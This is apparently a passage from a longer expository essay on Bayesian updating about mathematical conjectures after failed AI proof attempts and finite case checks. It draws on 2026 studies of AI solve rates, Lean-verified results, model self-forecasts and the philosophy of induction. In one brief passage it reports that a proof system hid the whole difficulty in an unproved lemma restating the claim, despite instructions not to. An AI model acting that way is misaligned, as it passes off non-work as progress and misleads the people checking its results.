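The balance could change as proof techniques improve. Aaronson thinks the proofs of VP ≠ VNP avoid the natural proofs barrier because they end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object to differ from every item on a list. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he recalls that he had never expected a proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. With ω now settled at 9/4, he feels "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow expects no such proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm.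 A reader of his post replied that the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, must once have looked similarly hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

How another year without an answer should change someone's credence that P ≠ NP depends partly on how likely they thought a proof was. Suppose two people both start at 96%, and both think that a year of AI research would find and publish a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem with probability 0.1 if one exists. The first expects the year's work to produce a proof with probability 0.5 if P ≠ NP, and the second with probability 0.01. If the year passes without a result, the first should fall to 93%, and the second should rise slightly, to 96.4%.

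## How often AI attempts succeed and how well the AI predicts it

An AI that updates on its own failures needs values for q_T, the chance that its attempts would have produced a proof if the claim is true, and q_F, the chance that they would have produced a disproof if it is false. News of solved problems can't supply these values. Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not" (reported in Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Estimating a success rate requires a list of conjectures fixed in advance and a count of the failures, and several studies from 2026 have both.

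### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints in a dataset, OpenConjecture. They drew 200 at random, each from a different paper, and gave them to OpenAI models in up to three passes. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, with the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures that were still unsettled, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest. Each later model also received the earlier attempts. A model could return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". The median attempt cost under $2 in every pass.

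| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 49 (24.5%) | 33 (16.5%) | 118 |
| 2 | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 11 (9.3%) | 92 |
| 3 | 92 | 6 (6.5%) | 11 (12.0%) | 75 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. They answered 41% in the first pass, 22% of the remaining conjectures in the second, and 18% of those still unanswered in the third. Counterexamples made up about 60% of the answers in the first pass and 58% in the second, but only 35% in the third.

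One would expect this shift if easy false claims are refuted first. Every field has standard examples that take little time to try, and once these have refuted the claims they can, proofs should make up more of what is left to find. A reviewing model judged that about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes were of this routine kind, but that five of the six from the third pass needed a choice that a specialist would not find by routine search.

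The counts don't establish this explanation. The third pass produced only 17 answers. If counterexamples had still made up 59% of answers, as they did in the first two passes combined, there would have been six or fewer about one time in 25. The models also changed between passes. GPT-6 Astra Pro may be better at proofs than its predecessors. It also had their notes, and seven of its eleven proofs built on the earlier attempts.

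Some of the answers may also be wrong. Jenne and colleagues had a new instance of the same model check each one, and it accepted 84% of them, including all 17 from the third pass. But a solver and a reviewer with the same weaknesses can miss the same errors, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates of newly solved problems. Nine of the proofs concerned claims already settled in a revision or a later preprint, and only three of those nine contained an independent argument.

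### How many of the unsettled conjectures are true?

If all 125 answers are correct, the sample contains at least 55 true claims and at least 70 false ones. The other 75 claims could be mostly true or mostly false. The two hypothetical cases below both fit these counts.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims among the 75 unsettled | 60 | 15 |
| True claims in the whole sample | 115 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
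| q_T | 55/115 = 0.48 | 55/70 = 0.79 |
| q_F | 70/85 = 0.82 | 70/130 = 0.54 |
| Share of true claims before the attempts | 57.5% | 35% |
| Share of true claims among the failures | 80% | 20% |

Three failed passes are good evidence for a conjecture in case A, but evidence against it in case B. We can't tell from the counts which case holds, because the share of conjectures that a model proves is the share that are true multiplied by q_T. The experiment measured only this product, 27.5%. To get q_T, we would have to divide it by the share that are true, which is unknown.

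The decline in counterexamples doesn't show that most of the remaining claims are true. The count fell from 49 to 15 to 6, or by roughly a factor of three each time. If that continued forever, only about three more would appear and nearly all the remaining claims would be true, but we can expect that only if every false claim is equally easy to refute. Suppose 60 of the 75 remaining claims are false and can be refuted only by constructions that no current model would find. The three passes would still have produced the same counts, just as the Air France search found nothing while the beacons were silent.

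By 17 October 2026, people and AI systems had proved 336 of the claims posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators and disproved 139, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. That is 2.4 proofs for every disproof, whereas in OpenConjecture counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 1.3 to 1. One likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians have had decades to look for easy counterexamples to Erdős's claims, while a conjecture in a new preprint may never have faced a serious attempt. An AI therefore shouldn't apply the ratio from one collection to the other.

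A better way to measure q_T is to test an AI on claims that the tester knows to be true but the AI cannot look up. The First Proof project comes close, using questions that its contributors have answered in their own research but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe its second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such questions and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of them. That suggests a high q_T for such problems, but the contributors chose questions with short proofs, so q_T for an open conjecture should be lower. Testers could estimate q_F in the same way, using claims they know to be false.

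### Results checked in Lean

Requiring a model to write its answer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, removes most of the doubt about correctness. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, that works this way. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to translate 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of them (9%). It also settled 9 of 353 statements taken from Erdős's problems.

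*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, August 2026) tested general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures. Each model had simple tools and one attempt per conjecture, and had to submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. With a limit of $50 per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. The newer Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the limit raised to $200.

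Success rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, going from $50 to $200 should add about six points, so the newer model and chance differences in the subset probably account for the rest of the gap between 30% and 44%. Extra spending also helped less than Koopman's search formula would predict. If each $50 had an independent 30% chance of settling a conjecture, as the formula assumes, $200 would settle 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The measured figure was far lower because the conjectures left unsettled after the first $50 are harder than those already settled.

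An AI can use the same rule to decide whether to keep working on a conjecture. Suppose it has spent $50 on one of these conjectures without success, as happens with 70% of them. Raising the spending to $500 each would settle another 10% of all the conjectures, so its chance of success with the extra $450 is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%.

One run settled 41 of the 100 conjectures in the subset, with about 23 proofs and 18 disproofs. These counts imply only that between 23% and 82% of the conjectures are true. Eight of the ten most expensive results in Adamczewski's list are proofs, which is consistent with the idea that refutable claims tend to be refuted early.

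These rates apply to the 492 conjectures, which Gemini selected as non-trivial, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. Adamczewski thinks that most have received little attention. A 30% chance of settling one of these conjectures is almost no evidence about the chance of settling Goldbach's conjecture.

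### Harder problems and repeated attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom measured how quickly the success rate falls as problems get harder. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that seemed the most interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

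The same model then made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. The results provide rare data on whether a second attempt gives a fresh chance of success.

| Conjectures | Attempts completed | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Problem 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Problem 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

Of the 192 attempts, 14 (7%) succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance, six successes in six attempts would be almost impossible. The counts imply that another attempt at the same problem succeeded about 76% of the time after a success and about 2% of the time after a failure. So most of the uncertainty is about whether the model can solve the problem at all, and one failure removes most of that uncertainty. Treating several attempts as independent would therefore greatly overstate q_T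 and q_F.

One system may fail to resolve a conjecture that another resolves soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, records that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been resolved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Every attempt in the original paper had failed on 12 of those 17. An AI forecasting its next attempt therefore needs recent figures. But when it updates on a failure from August, it should use the success rate of the system that failed in August, because q_T and q_F describe the attempts actually made.

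### Misstated conjectures and false disproofs

A valid disproof doesn't settle a conjecture if it refutes a statement the author never meant. Some of the counterexamples in OpenConjecture were suspiciously simple, such as the trivial group, which has only one element, or a graph with a single vertex. Reviewing models rated a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes as probably exploiting a missing condition or a slip in the wording. Mathematicians often state their assumptions only once, in an introduction, or leave them out because specialists already know them, so a model that takes the conjecture literally can "refute" it with a case the author meant to exclude.

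Lean doesn't remove this problem, because it checks the proof and not the translation. Adamczewski (2026) announced the OEIS results in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, sent to a mailing list for people who study integer sequences. Readers found two false disproofs within hours. In one, the translation had confused one sequence with another. In the other, the conjecture was about every positive integer, but the Lean version also included 0, and the disproof used only n = 0. Each disproof had cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski advised readers to distrust any result that cost less than $5.

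Faulty translations can produce false proofs too. One OEIS conjecture is that, after a shift, a sequence matches another one shown in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof took one line.

Bayes' rule shows why the price is informative. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture and thinks there is a 5% chance that the Lean version is misstated in a way that makes it false. The AI would disprove a misstated version with probability 0.9, and a faithful version of a false conjecture with probability 0.3. Suppose it then finds a disproof that Lean accepts.

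- The statement is misstated, and the AI disproves it: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- The statement is faithful and false, and the AI disproves it: 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057

The probability of a misstatement is now 0.045/0.102, or 0.44. If the conjecture was misstated, the disproof is irrelevant to the real conjecture, which keeps its credence of 0.8. The AI's credence in the real conjecture is therefore 0.44 × 0.8, or 0.35, even though the computer has verified every step of the disproof.

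The credence should also depend on how much the disproof cost. For example, the AI might disprove a misstated version cheaply with probability 0.8 and expensively with probability 0.1, while for a faithful but false version those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.25. The credence in the real conjecture is then still 0.65 after a cheap disproof, but 0.08 after an expensive one. All these probabilities are invented, but the large difference between the two results supports Adamczewski's advice.

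To catch misstatements early, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their system to prove that the formal definition of each sequence gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. This check would not catch the confusion of sequences above, which involved a second sequence that the conjecture mentions. They also reviewed the results by hand and counted only those that were correctly formalised. Adamczewski's 147 had no such review, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. For two of the Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues' system settled an unintended reading before they noticed that the word "density" was ambiguous. They corrected the statements, and the system settled those as well.

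Misstatements also distort later updates. If many of the recorded disproofs exploited slips in a conjecture's wording, the measured q_F is too high for carefully stated conjectures. An AI that relies on this record will raise its credence in such a conjecture too much when it finds no counterexample.

### Forecasts of success in geometric analysis

An AI has no measured success rate for a new conjecture, so it may have to rely on its own forecast. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested such forecasts at Princeton. On 12 August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes through differential equations. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling and state its estimate for each. It then worked on them until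 1 September.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. For the other two, the model's answers used conditions missing from the written question. One of these questions allowed a parameter to be zero, which reduced its main equation to 0 = 0. Of the remaining 87 problems, the model settled 9, or 10.3%. Its mean forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 successes.

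The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 0.5 every time. Forecasting 0.10 every time would have scored 0.09.

The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with a tie counting as half. Random forecasts give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 9 solved and 78 unsolved problems form 702 such pairs, and the model ranked about 501 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70.

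This evidence is thin, partly because five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links in a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for random ranking. They also don't report how much effort went into each problem, so the model may have settled more of the problems it ranked highest because it spent more effort on them.

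The way the model chose its problems probably explains part of its overconfidence. Even a forecaster whose errors average zero will overrate some problems and underrate others. If it keeps only the problems it rates above 50%, it keeps a disproportionate share of the ones it overrated. Any AI that uses its own forecasts to choose problems runs the same risk.

Another cause was that the model mistook partial progress for an almost complete proof. It gave itself an 85% chance of solving a problem about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the problem to checking the signs of two quantities, but couldn't determine them. In another study, OpenConjecture, the median unsettled attempt contained between five and eight proved statements, depending on the pass, and seemed close to success. But neither an attempt's length nor its number of proved statements predicted whether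 the next pass would settle the conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that AlphaProof Nexus often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original claim in different words, even though it was instructed not to.

Dividing the stated odds by 16 can make such forecasts more usable, because it lowers the expected number of successes to nine without changing the ranking.

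| Forecast | Problems | Successes expected from the forecasts | Expected after dividing the odds by 16 | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

For example, a forecast of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 16 gives odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.2. The number 16 comes from the same 87 problems it corrects, so it needs testing on new ones, and it may not suit another model or field. The Air France analysts made a milder correction of the same kind when they capped every sensor at 0.9.

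### What an inflated forecast does to a credence

Overconfidence about success makes an AI read too much into its own failure. How much damage this does depends on how the AI divided its effort, because the Princeton forecasts concerned success in either direction. The chance of settling a claim combines both kinds of success:

chance of settling = p × q_T + (1 − p) × q_F

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture and forecasts a 61.7% chance of settling it, when the true chance is 10.3%. If it looks only for a proof, q_F is 0. Its forecast then implies that q_T, its chance of settling the conjecture if it is true, is 0.617/0.8, or 0.77, while the correct value is 0.103/0.8, or 0.13. After failing, it multiplies its odds of 4 by 0.23 when it should multiply them by 0.87. Because it overestimated its chance of success, its credence drops to 0.48 instead of 0.78.

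| The AI's attempts | Credence after failure, using the forecast | Credence after failure, using the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof attempts only | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Equally likely to settle true and false claims | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Better at disproofs | 0.95 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the AI thinks it had a 0.90 chance of disproving the conjecture if it was false and a 0.55 chance of proving it if it was true. Both figures are six times too high. Here overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the AI nearly certain of the conjecture because it failed to refute it. In the middle row, the error doesn't distort the credence, since q_T and q_F are equal and cancel, but the AI will still waste time on problems it can't settle.

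When an AI has about a one in ten chance of settling a problem, failing to settle it should change its credence in the claim very little. A large change suggests that the AI has overrated its own attempts.

An AI can make its credences easier to check by forecasting proofs and disproofs separately. Over a few hundred conjectures, anyone can compare those forecasts with how many of each the AI finds. If it finds far fewer proofs than it forecast, then either its credences in the claims are too high or q_T, its estimated chance of proving a true claim, is too high. Testing the AI on claims known to be true can separate the two errors.

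## What checking many cases can show

The most common way to try to disprove a conjecture about whole numbers is to have a computer test 1, 2, 3 and so on up to some limit N. If every case passes, this is a failed search for a counterexample. The computer has not tried to prove anything, so q_T is 0 and the rule for failed attempts becomes

new odds = old odds / (1 − q_F)

Here 1 − q_F is the chance that, if the conjecture is false, its first counterexample is larger than N. How much a check up to a billion supports a conjecture therefore depends on where the first counterexample would probably be if the conjecture were false. The check is strong evidence if that counterexample would almost certainly be below 1,000, and nearly worthless if it would probably be beyond 10⁵⁰.

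### Priors on the size of the first counterexample

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture after a check up to 10⁹, and a further check up to 10¹⁸ finds no counterexample. How much the AI should raise its credence depends on its prior for the size of the first counterexample. This prior is the probability the AI would assign to each possible size before any check, assuming the conjecture is false. Three kinds of prior give very different answers.

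- **Rule of succession.** Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule treats the cases as independent trials with the same unknown failure rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n passes in n trials, the next case passes with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the first N cases all pass is 1/(N + 1).
- **Even spread over the number of digits.** The first counterexample is as likely to have 5 digits as 15. This prior needs a maximum length, because nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many lengths.
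- **Heavy tail.** There is no maximum, and enormous numbers keep a substantial share of the probability. In the version used here, the chance that the first counterexample exceeds 10ᵏ is 1/k.

| Prior | Chance that a false conjecture that passed up to 10⁹ also passes up to 10¹⁸ | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | one in a billion | 0.9999999998 |
| Even spread, up to 20 digits | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0.96 |
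| Heavy tail | 9/18 = 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Even spread, up to 100 digits | 82/91 = 0.90 | 0.82 |

The rule of succession is the worst guide of the three. It can give too much weight to the cases checked, because it treats whole numbers as interchangeable although their properties change with size. In its pure form, it can also give them too little weight, because it sets aside no probability for the conjecture being true. After n passes, it gives about an even chance of a failure among the next n cases, however large n is, and a probability of 0 that every case passes.

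A simple model gives some support for the heavy tail. If only primes can be exceptions, and each prime p is independently an exception with probability 1/p, then the chance of finding no exception up to x falls in proportion to 1/log x, which is the 1/k rule.

Software errors limit what any check can show. If there is a 1% chance that a bug would hide a counterexample, 1 − q_F is at least 0.01, so no check with that program can multiply the odds by more than 100. Even under the rule of succession, the credence in the example would not rise above about 0.998.

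An AI can also use these priors to decide when to stop checking. Extending the check from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ takes nine times as many tests as all the previous tests combined. Under the heavy-tailed prior, the AI's credence that the conjecture is false is now 0.11, and a false conjecture that has passed every test up to 10¹⁸ has a 1/19 chance of failing before 10¹⁹. The extra tests therefore have about a 0.006 chance of finding a counterexample.

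### Baker's argument and the replies

The philosopher Alan Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that checking cases should not raise anyone's credence in a claim about all numbers. He called a number "minute" if a person could write it down in ordinary decimal notation, allowing powers such as 10⁸⁰⁰ but not powers of powers. His argument runs as follows:

1. Every case that anyone can check is minute, and infinitely many numbers are not.
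2. Size affects the properties of numbers. For example, primes are about four times as common between 200 and 300 as they are near 10¹⁰.
3. Any checked sample is therefore biased, as well as being an infinitely small part of the whole.
4. So the sample gives no support to a claim about all numbers.

*Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau, 2021) gives an example that shows the appeal of this argument. Someone who has forgotten their trigonometry could test the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 on 4 × 10¹⁸ randomly chosen angles. This seems to be better evidence for the identity than checking the first 4 × 10¹⁸ whole numbers is for a claim about all whole numbers, because the angles come from the whole range, while no finite check can cover the whole numbers evenly.

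Gowers replies that the bias matters only if there is reason to think small numbers are unrepresentative, and that this varies from problem to problem. If the largest possible value of some simple quantity for networks of n points were n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might be convinced that it was always n − 1, because a more complicated formula would almost certainly have given a different value by then. In number theory he would want to check much further.

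Franklin points out that the bias does not undermine modest conclusions, such as that the next number will also pass. He adds that biased evidence can still have some value, just as seeing only white swans in Europe is some reason to expect white swans elsewhere. (Australia's black swans show how such evidence can mislead.) Franklin accepts that checked cases are weaker evidence in mathematics than in other subjects, because a claim may fail for a reason that applies only to huge numbers.

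We can reply more directly with Bayes' rule. A passed check is no evidence only if q_F is 0, meaning we are certain in advance that the first counterexample is not among the numbers checked. Nobody can be certain of that for a typical conjecture. It doesn't matter that the checked numbers are an infinitely small share of all numbers, because q_F depends on how probable it is that the first counterexample is among them. So Baker's argument can show at most that a passed check is weak evidence.

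Paseau also argues that most of the value of checking comes early. If each passed case raises the credence, the increases must eventually become negligible, because the credence can never exceed 1. In one of his models, the number 0 passes with probability 0.79, 1 then passes with probability 0.93, and 2 then passes with probability 0.97. The risk of failure keeps falling to about a third of its previous value with each number. Before any checking, the chance that every number passes is 0.71. It rises to 0.99 after three passes and 0.99999 after ten.

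This refutes the view that larger cases are always better evidence because they are always riskier. If each case were riskier than the one before, the chance that all of them pass would be 0, and no finite check could raise it. But the argument doesn't show where the valuable early stretch ends. Under the heavy-tailed prior, the AI in the example would have to check cases up to about 10²²³ to reach a credence of 0.99. As Paseau acknowledges, a sceptic can accept his argument and still say that every number anyone has checked is too small.

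In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Baker still holds that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now thinks the bias makes them better evidence. The numbers up to 1,000 include most of the smallest examples of important properties, and many rare combinations of them. For instance, 144 is the only number above 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number. Such cases are especially likely to refute a general claim. Baker compares them to professional athletes, who are a harder test of a supposed limit on human strength than people chosen at random.

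That is a good reason to test small numbers first, but doing so seldom helps with a published conjecture, because its author has usually tested them already.

Baker also observes that mathematicians rarely test large numbers chosen at random, even when they easily could. An AI often should test them. Suppose one in every 1,000 numbers above 10⁴⁰ is a counterexample, and no smaller number is. Testing in order would never reach a counterexample, but testing 10,000 random 50-digit numbers would find one with probability 0.99995. The method fails if counterexamples are extremely rare, or if testing one number requires a count over all the smaller ones.

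### Cases where long agreement ended

Baker recounts that in 1919 Pólya counted the prime factors of each number with repetitions, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n had an odd number of prime factors, and he suggested that this might always be so. The conjecture was plausible because every prime has exactly one prime factor, and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number of them.

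The conjecture also implied some unlikely relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which gave a theoretical reason to doubt it. In 1958 Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere below e⁸³², or about 10³⁶¹, but he did not identify a counterexample. Lehman found one in 1960, at 906,180,359, and in 1980 Tanaka proved that the smallest is 906,150,257.

Baker thinks Pólya was still justified in looking for a proof, since good evidence can support a false claim. But 1,500 cases were not much evidence. Under the heavy-tailed prior, a false conjecture that holds up to 1,500 has about a 35% chance of holding as far as Pólya's did.

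A much longer run of agreement comes from comparing the number of primes up to x with an estimate called the logarithmic integral, Li(x). This is the area under the curve 1/log t from t = 2 to t = x, where log is the natural logarithm. In every case anyone has computed, Li(x) is larger than the number of primes. The excess is about 1,700 at x = 10⁹ and about 22 million at x = 10¹⁸, so the claim that Li(x) is always larger seems to become safer as x grows.

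In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the number of primes up to x overtakes Li(x) infinitely often. Stanley Skewes showed in 1933 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, this first happens before 10^(10^(10^34)), now known as Skewes's number. According to Paseau, the bound has since come down to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The new bound removed Baker's only example of a claim that might hold for every "minute" number and then fail, because 10³¹⁶ is itself minute in Baker's sense.

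The growing excess is misleading because the fluctuations in the number of primes also grow. Their natural scale is √x/log x, and the excess is about 1.1 times this at 10⁹ and 0.9 times at 10¹⁸, so it isn't growing relative to that scale. Littlewood showed that the fluctuations sometimes exceed this scale by a factor proportional to log log log x. But log log log x is 1.1 at 10⁹, 1.3 at 10¹⁸ and still only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶, so it would look almost constant in any table a computer could produce.

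An AI that used the even spread with a maximum of 100 digits would have ruled out such a late failure in advance, and it would have become certain of a false claim after checking up to 10¹⁰⁰. Under the heavy-tailed prior, a false conjecture that has passed every check up to 10¹⁸ still has a probability of 18/316, or about 0.06, of having its first counterexample beyond 10³¹⁶.

Gowers gives an example in which the pattern is in the digits of a single number:

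e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) is not an integer, but its first twelve decimal places are all 9s, so anyone who stopped there might conclude that it was. It is the sum of a series that begins with the integer 640320³ + 744. The next term is about −196,884 divided by the number itself, or −7.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the terms after that are even smaller.

If the number is not an integer, the probability of seeing twelve 9s after the decimal point is higher than the one-in-a-trillion chance of getting them by accident, because a hidden reason could bring the number that close to an integer. Suppose an AI starts with a probability of 0.001 that the number is an integer and 0.001 that it is not an integer but some hidden reason brings it at least this close to one. After seeing the twelve 9s, the AI should regard these two explanations as equally likely, so its credence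 that the number is an integer should be about 0.5.

Gowers contrasts this pattern, which ends late, with a possible bias in the digits of π, which would have to start late. Most mathematicians believe that every string of digits occurs in π as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has seen any sign of a bias in the first 62.8 trillion digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for one to begin after that. An AI should therefore ask what could make a conjecture fail, and whether that cause would already be visible in the cases checked.

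### Counterexamples from the OEIS in 2026

The AI disproofs of OEIS conjectures show how large counterexamples to less famous claims can be. Adamczewski lists the 100 most expensive results, and 20 of them are disproofs that give a particular number as a counterexample.

| Size of the counterexample | Disproofs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10³ | 1 | 60 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 9 | 550,172 |
| 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 5 | 800,322,180 |
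| 10⁹ to 10¹⁸ | 4 | 23,492,890,653,051 |
| Above 10¹⁸ | 1 | 28,996,592,704,045,424,640 |

Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that dividing the numbers 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3 and so on by n always produces every possible remainder before the list reaches 2(p − 1) entries, where p is the nth prime. The conjecture fails for n = 550,172, where the remainder 63,945 is still missing after 2(p − 1) entries.

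Four of the five counterexamples above 10⁹ are below 10¹⁸. If that proportion held for all false conjectures that pass up to 10⁹, only one in five would also pass up to 10¹⁸, and passing would raise a credence of 0.8 to 0.95. The increase should be smaller, because the list can include only counterexamples that the models managed to find and verify, and there may be many more beyond their reach. The listed numbers are also not necessarily the smallest counterexamples, and the list leaves out the easiest disproofs.

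Several of the refuted conjectures already had a list of exceptions. In 2009 Sun conjectured that every odd number 2n − 1 is the sum of a prime and two terms built in a certain way from powers of 2, except when n is below 11 or equal to 13, 16 or 992. Another exception is n = 716,993,899. In 2022 Antti Karttunen conjectured that a certain function leaves only nine numbers unchanged, the largest about 2 billion. It also leaves the 20-digit number in the table unchanged. When known exceptions are scattered and become gradually rarer, an AI should expect more of them beyond the range anyone has checked.

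Some counterexamples depend on rare primes. In 2019 Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski proposed a test for primes based on the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, but it wrongly accepts 283,686,649, the square of 16,843. The number 16,843 is a Wolstenholme prime, a prime p for which the numerator of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(p − 1) is divisible by p³ and not just by p². Another conjecture fails just below the square of 1,093, a Wieferich prime, which is a prime p for which p² divides 2^(p−1) − 1. If the relevant remainders behave as if random, a prime p has roughly a 1/p chance of being either type, which is the assumption behind the heavy-tailed prior.

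Someone who suspected this cause could find the counterexample by testing the squares of known Wolstenholme primes, without checking hundreds of millions of smaller numbers. Similarly, the 20-digit number in the table is 2¹³ × 3⁶ × 5 × 7⁶ × 13⁴ × 17², so a search that builds numbers out of small primes could reach it without testing everything below it. An estimate of q_F should therefore account for which numbers a search tested and why, as well as how far it went.

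### The Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. David Barina's computations have confirmed the conjecture for every starting number up to 2⁶⁸ and, by 2025, up to 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, but no one has proved or disproved it.

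Suppose an AI had a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture when the limit was 2⁶⁸. The new limit is eight times as large but is only about one digit longer.

| Prior | Odds multiplied by | Credence at 2⁷¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 8 | 0.986 |
| Heavy tail | 71/68 = 1.04 | 0.904 |
| Even spread, up to 100 digits | 1.01 | 0.901 |

The last two rows are more reasonable, so the extra computation should hardly change the AI's credence.

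The Collatz conjecture could fail in two ways. A starting number might lead into a loop that doesn't include 1, which a computer could detect, or its path might grow forever. In the second case, following the path would never show whether it was about to come down. Unlike Euler's conjecture about 8n + 3, the Collatz conjecture could therefore be false without any finite calculation showing it. The check still rules out both kinds of failure for the starting numbers it covers, because all their paths reached 1.

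### Signs that small cases are or are not representative

Checked cases count for more when the claim becomes easier to satisfy as numbers grow. *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) gives the example of Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between N² and (N + 1)². The expected number of primes in that gap is about N/log N, which is 4 for N = 10, 145 for N = 1,000 and 72,000 for N = 1,000,000. If the conjecture is false, it probably first fails at a small N, so a check that finds no failure is strong evidence for it. But a growing margin is reassuring only if it also grows relative to the fluctuations, as the logarithmic integral shows.

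A theorem about large numbers can also make a check more valuable. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. An early estimate of "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), a number with about 6.8 million digits, so nobody could check all the smaller cases. Harald Helfgott completed the proof for all odd numbers from 7 upwards in 2013. If a computer can check every case up to such a bound, the check completes the proof. Even if nobody knows the bound, Paseau argues that the checked cases deserve more weight, because the theorem means there can be only finitely many exceptions.

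Small cases are poor evidence when few of them test the claim. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, and mathematicians conjecture that every perfect number is even. The only perfect numbers up to 1,000 are 6, 28 and 496, so checking all 1,000 numbers produces just three confirming examples.

Checked cases are also poor evidence when the claim becomes harder to satisfy as numbers grow. Baker's example is the claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. Larger numbers have more cubes below them, which gives more chances for a counterexample, and the smallest counterexample is 87,539,319.

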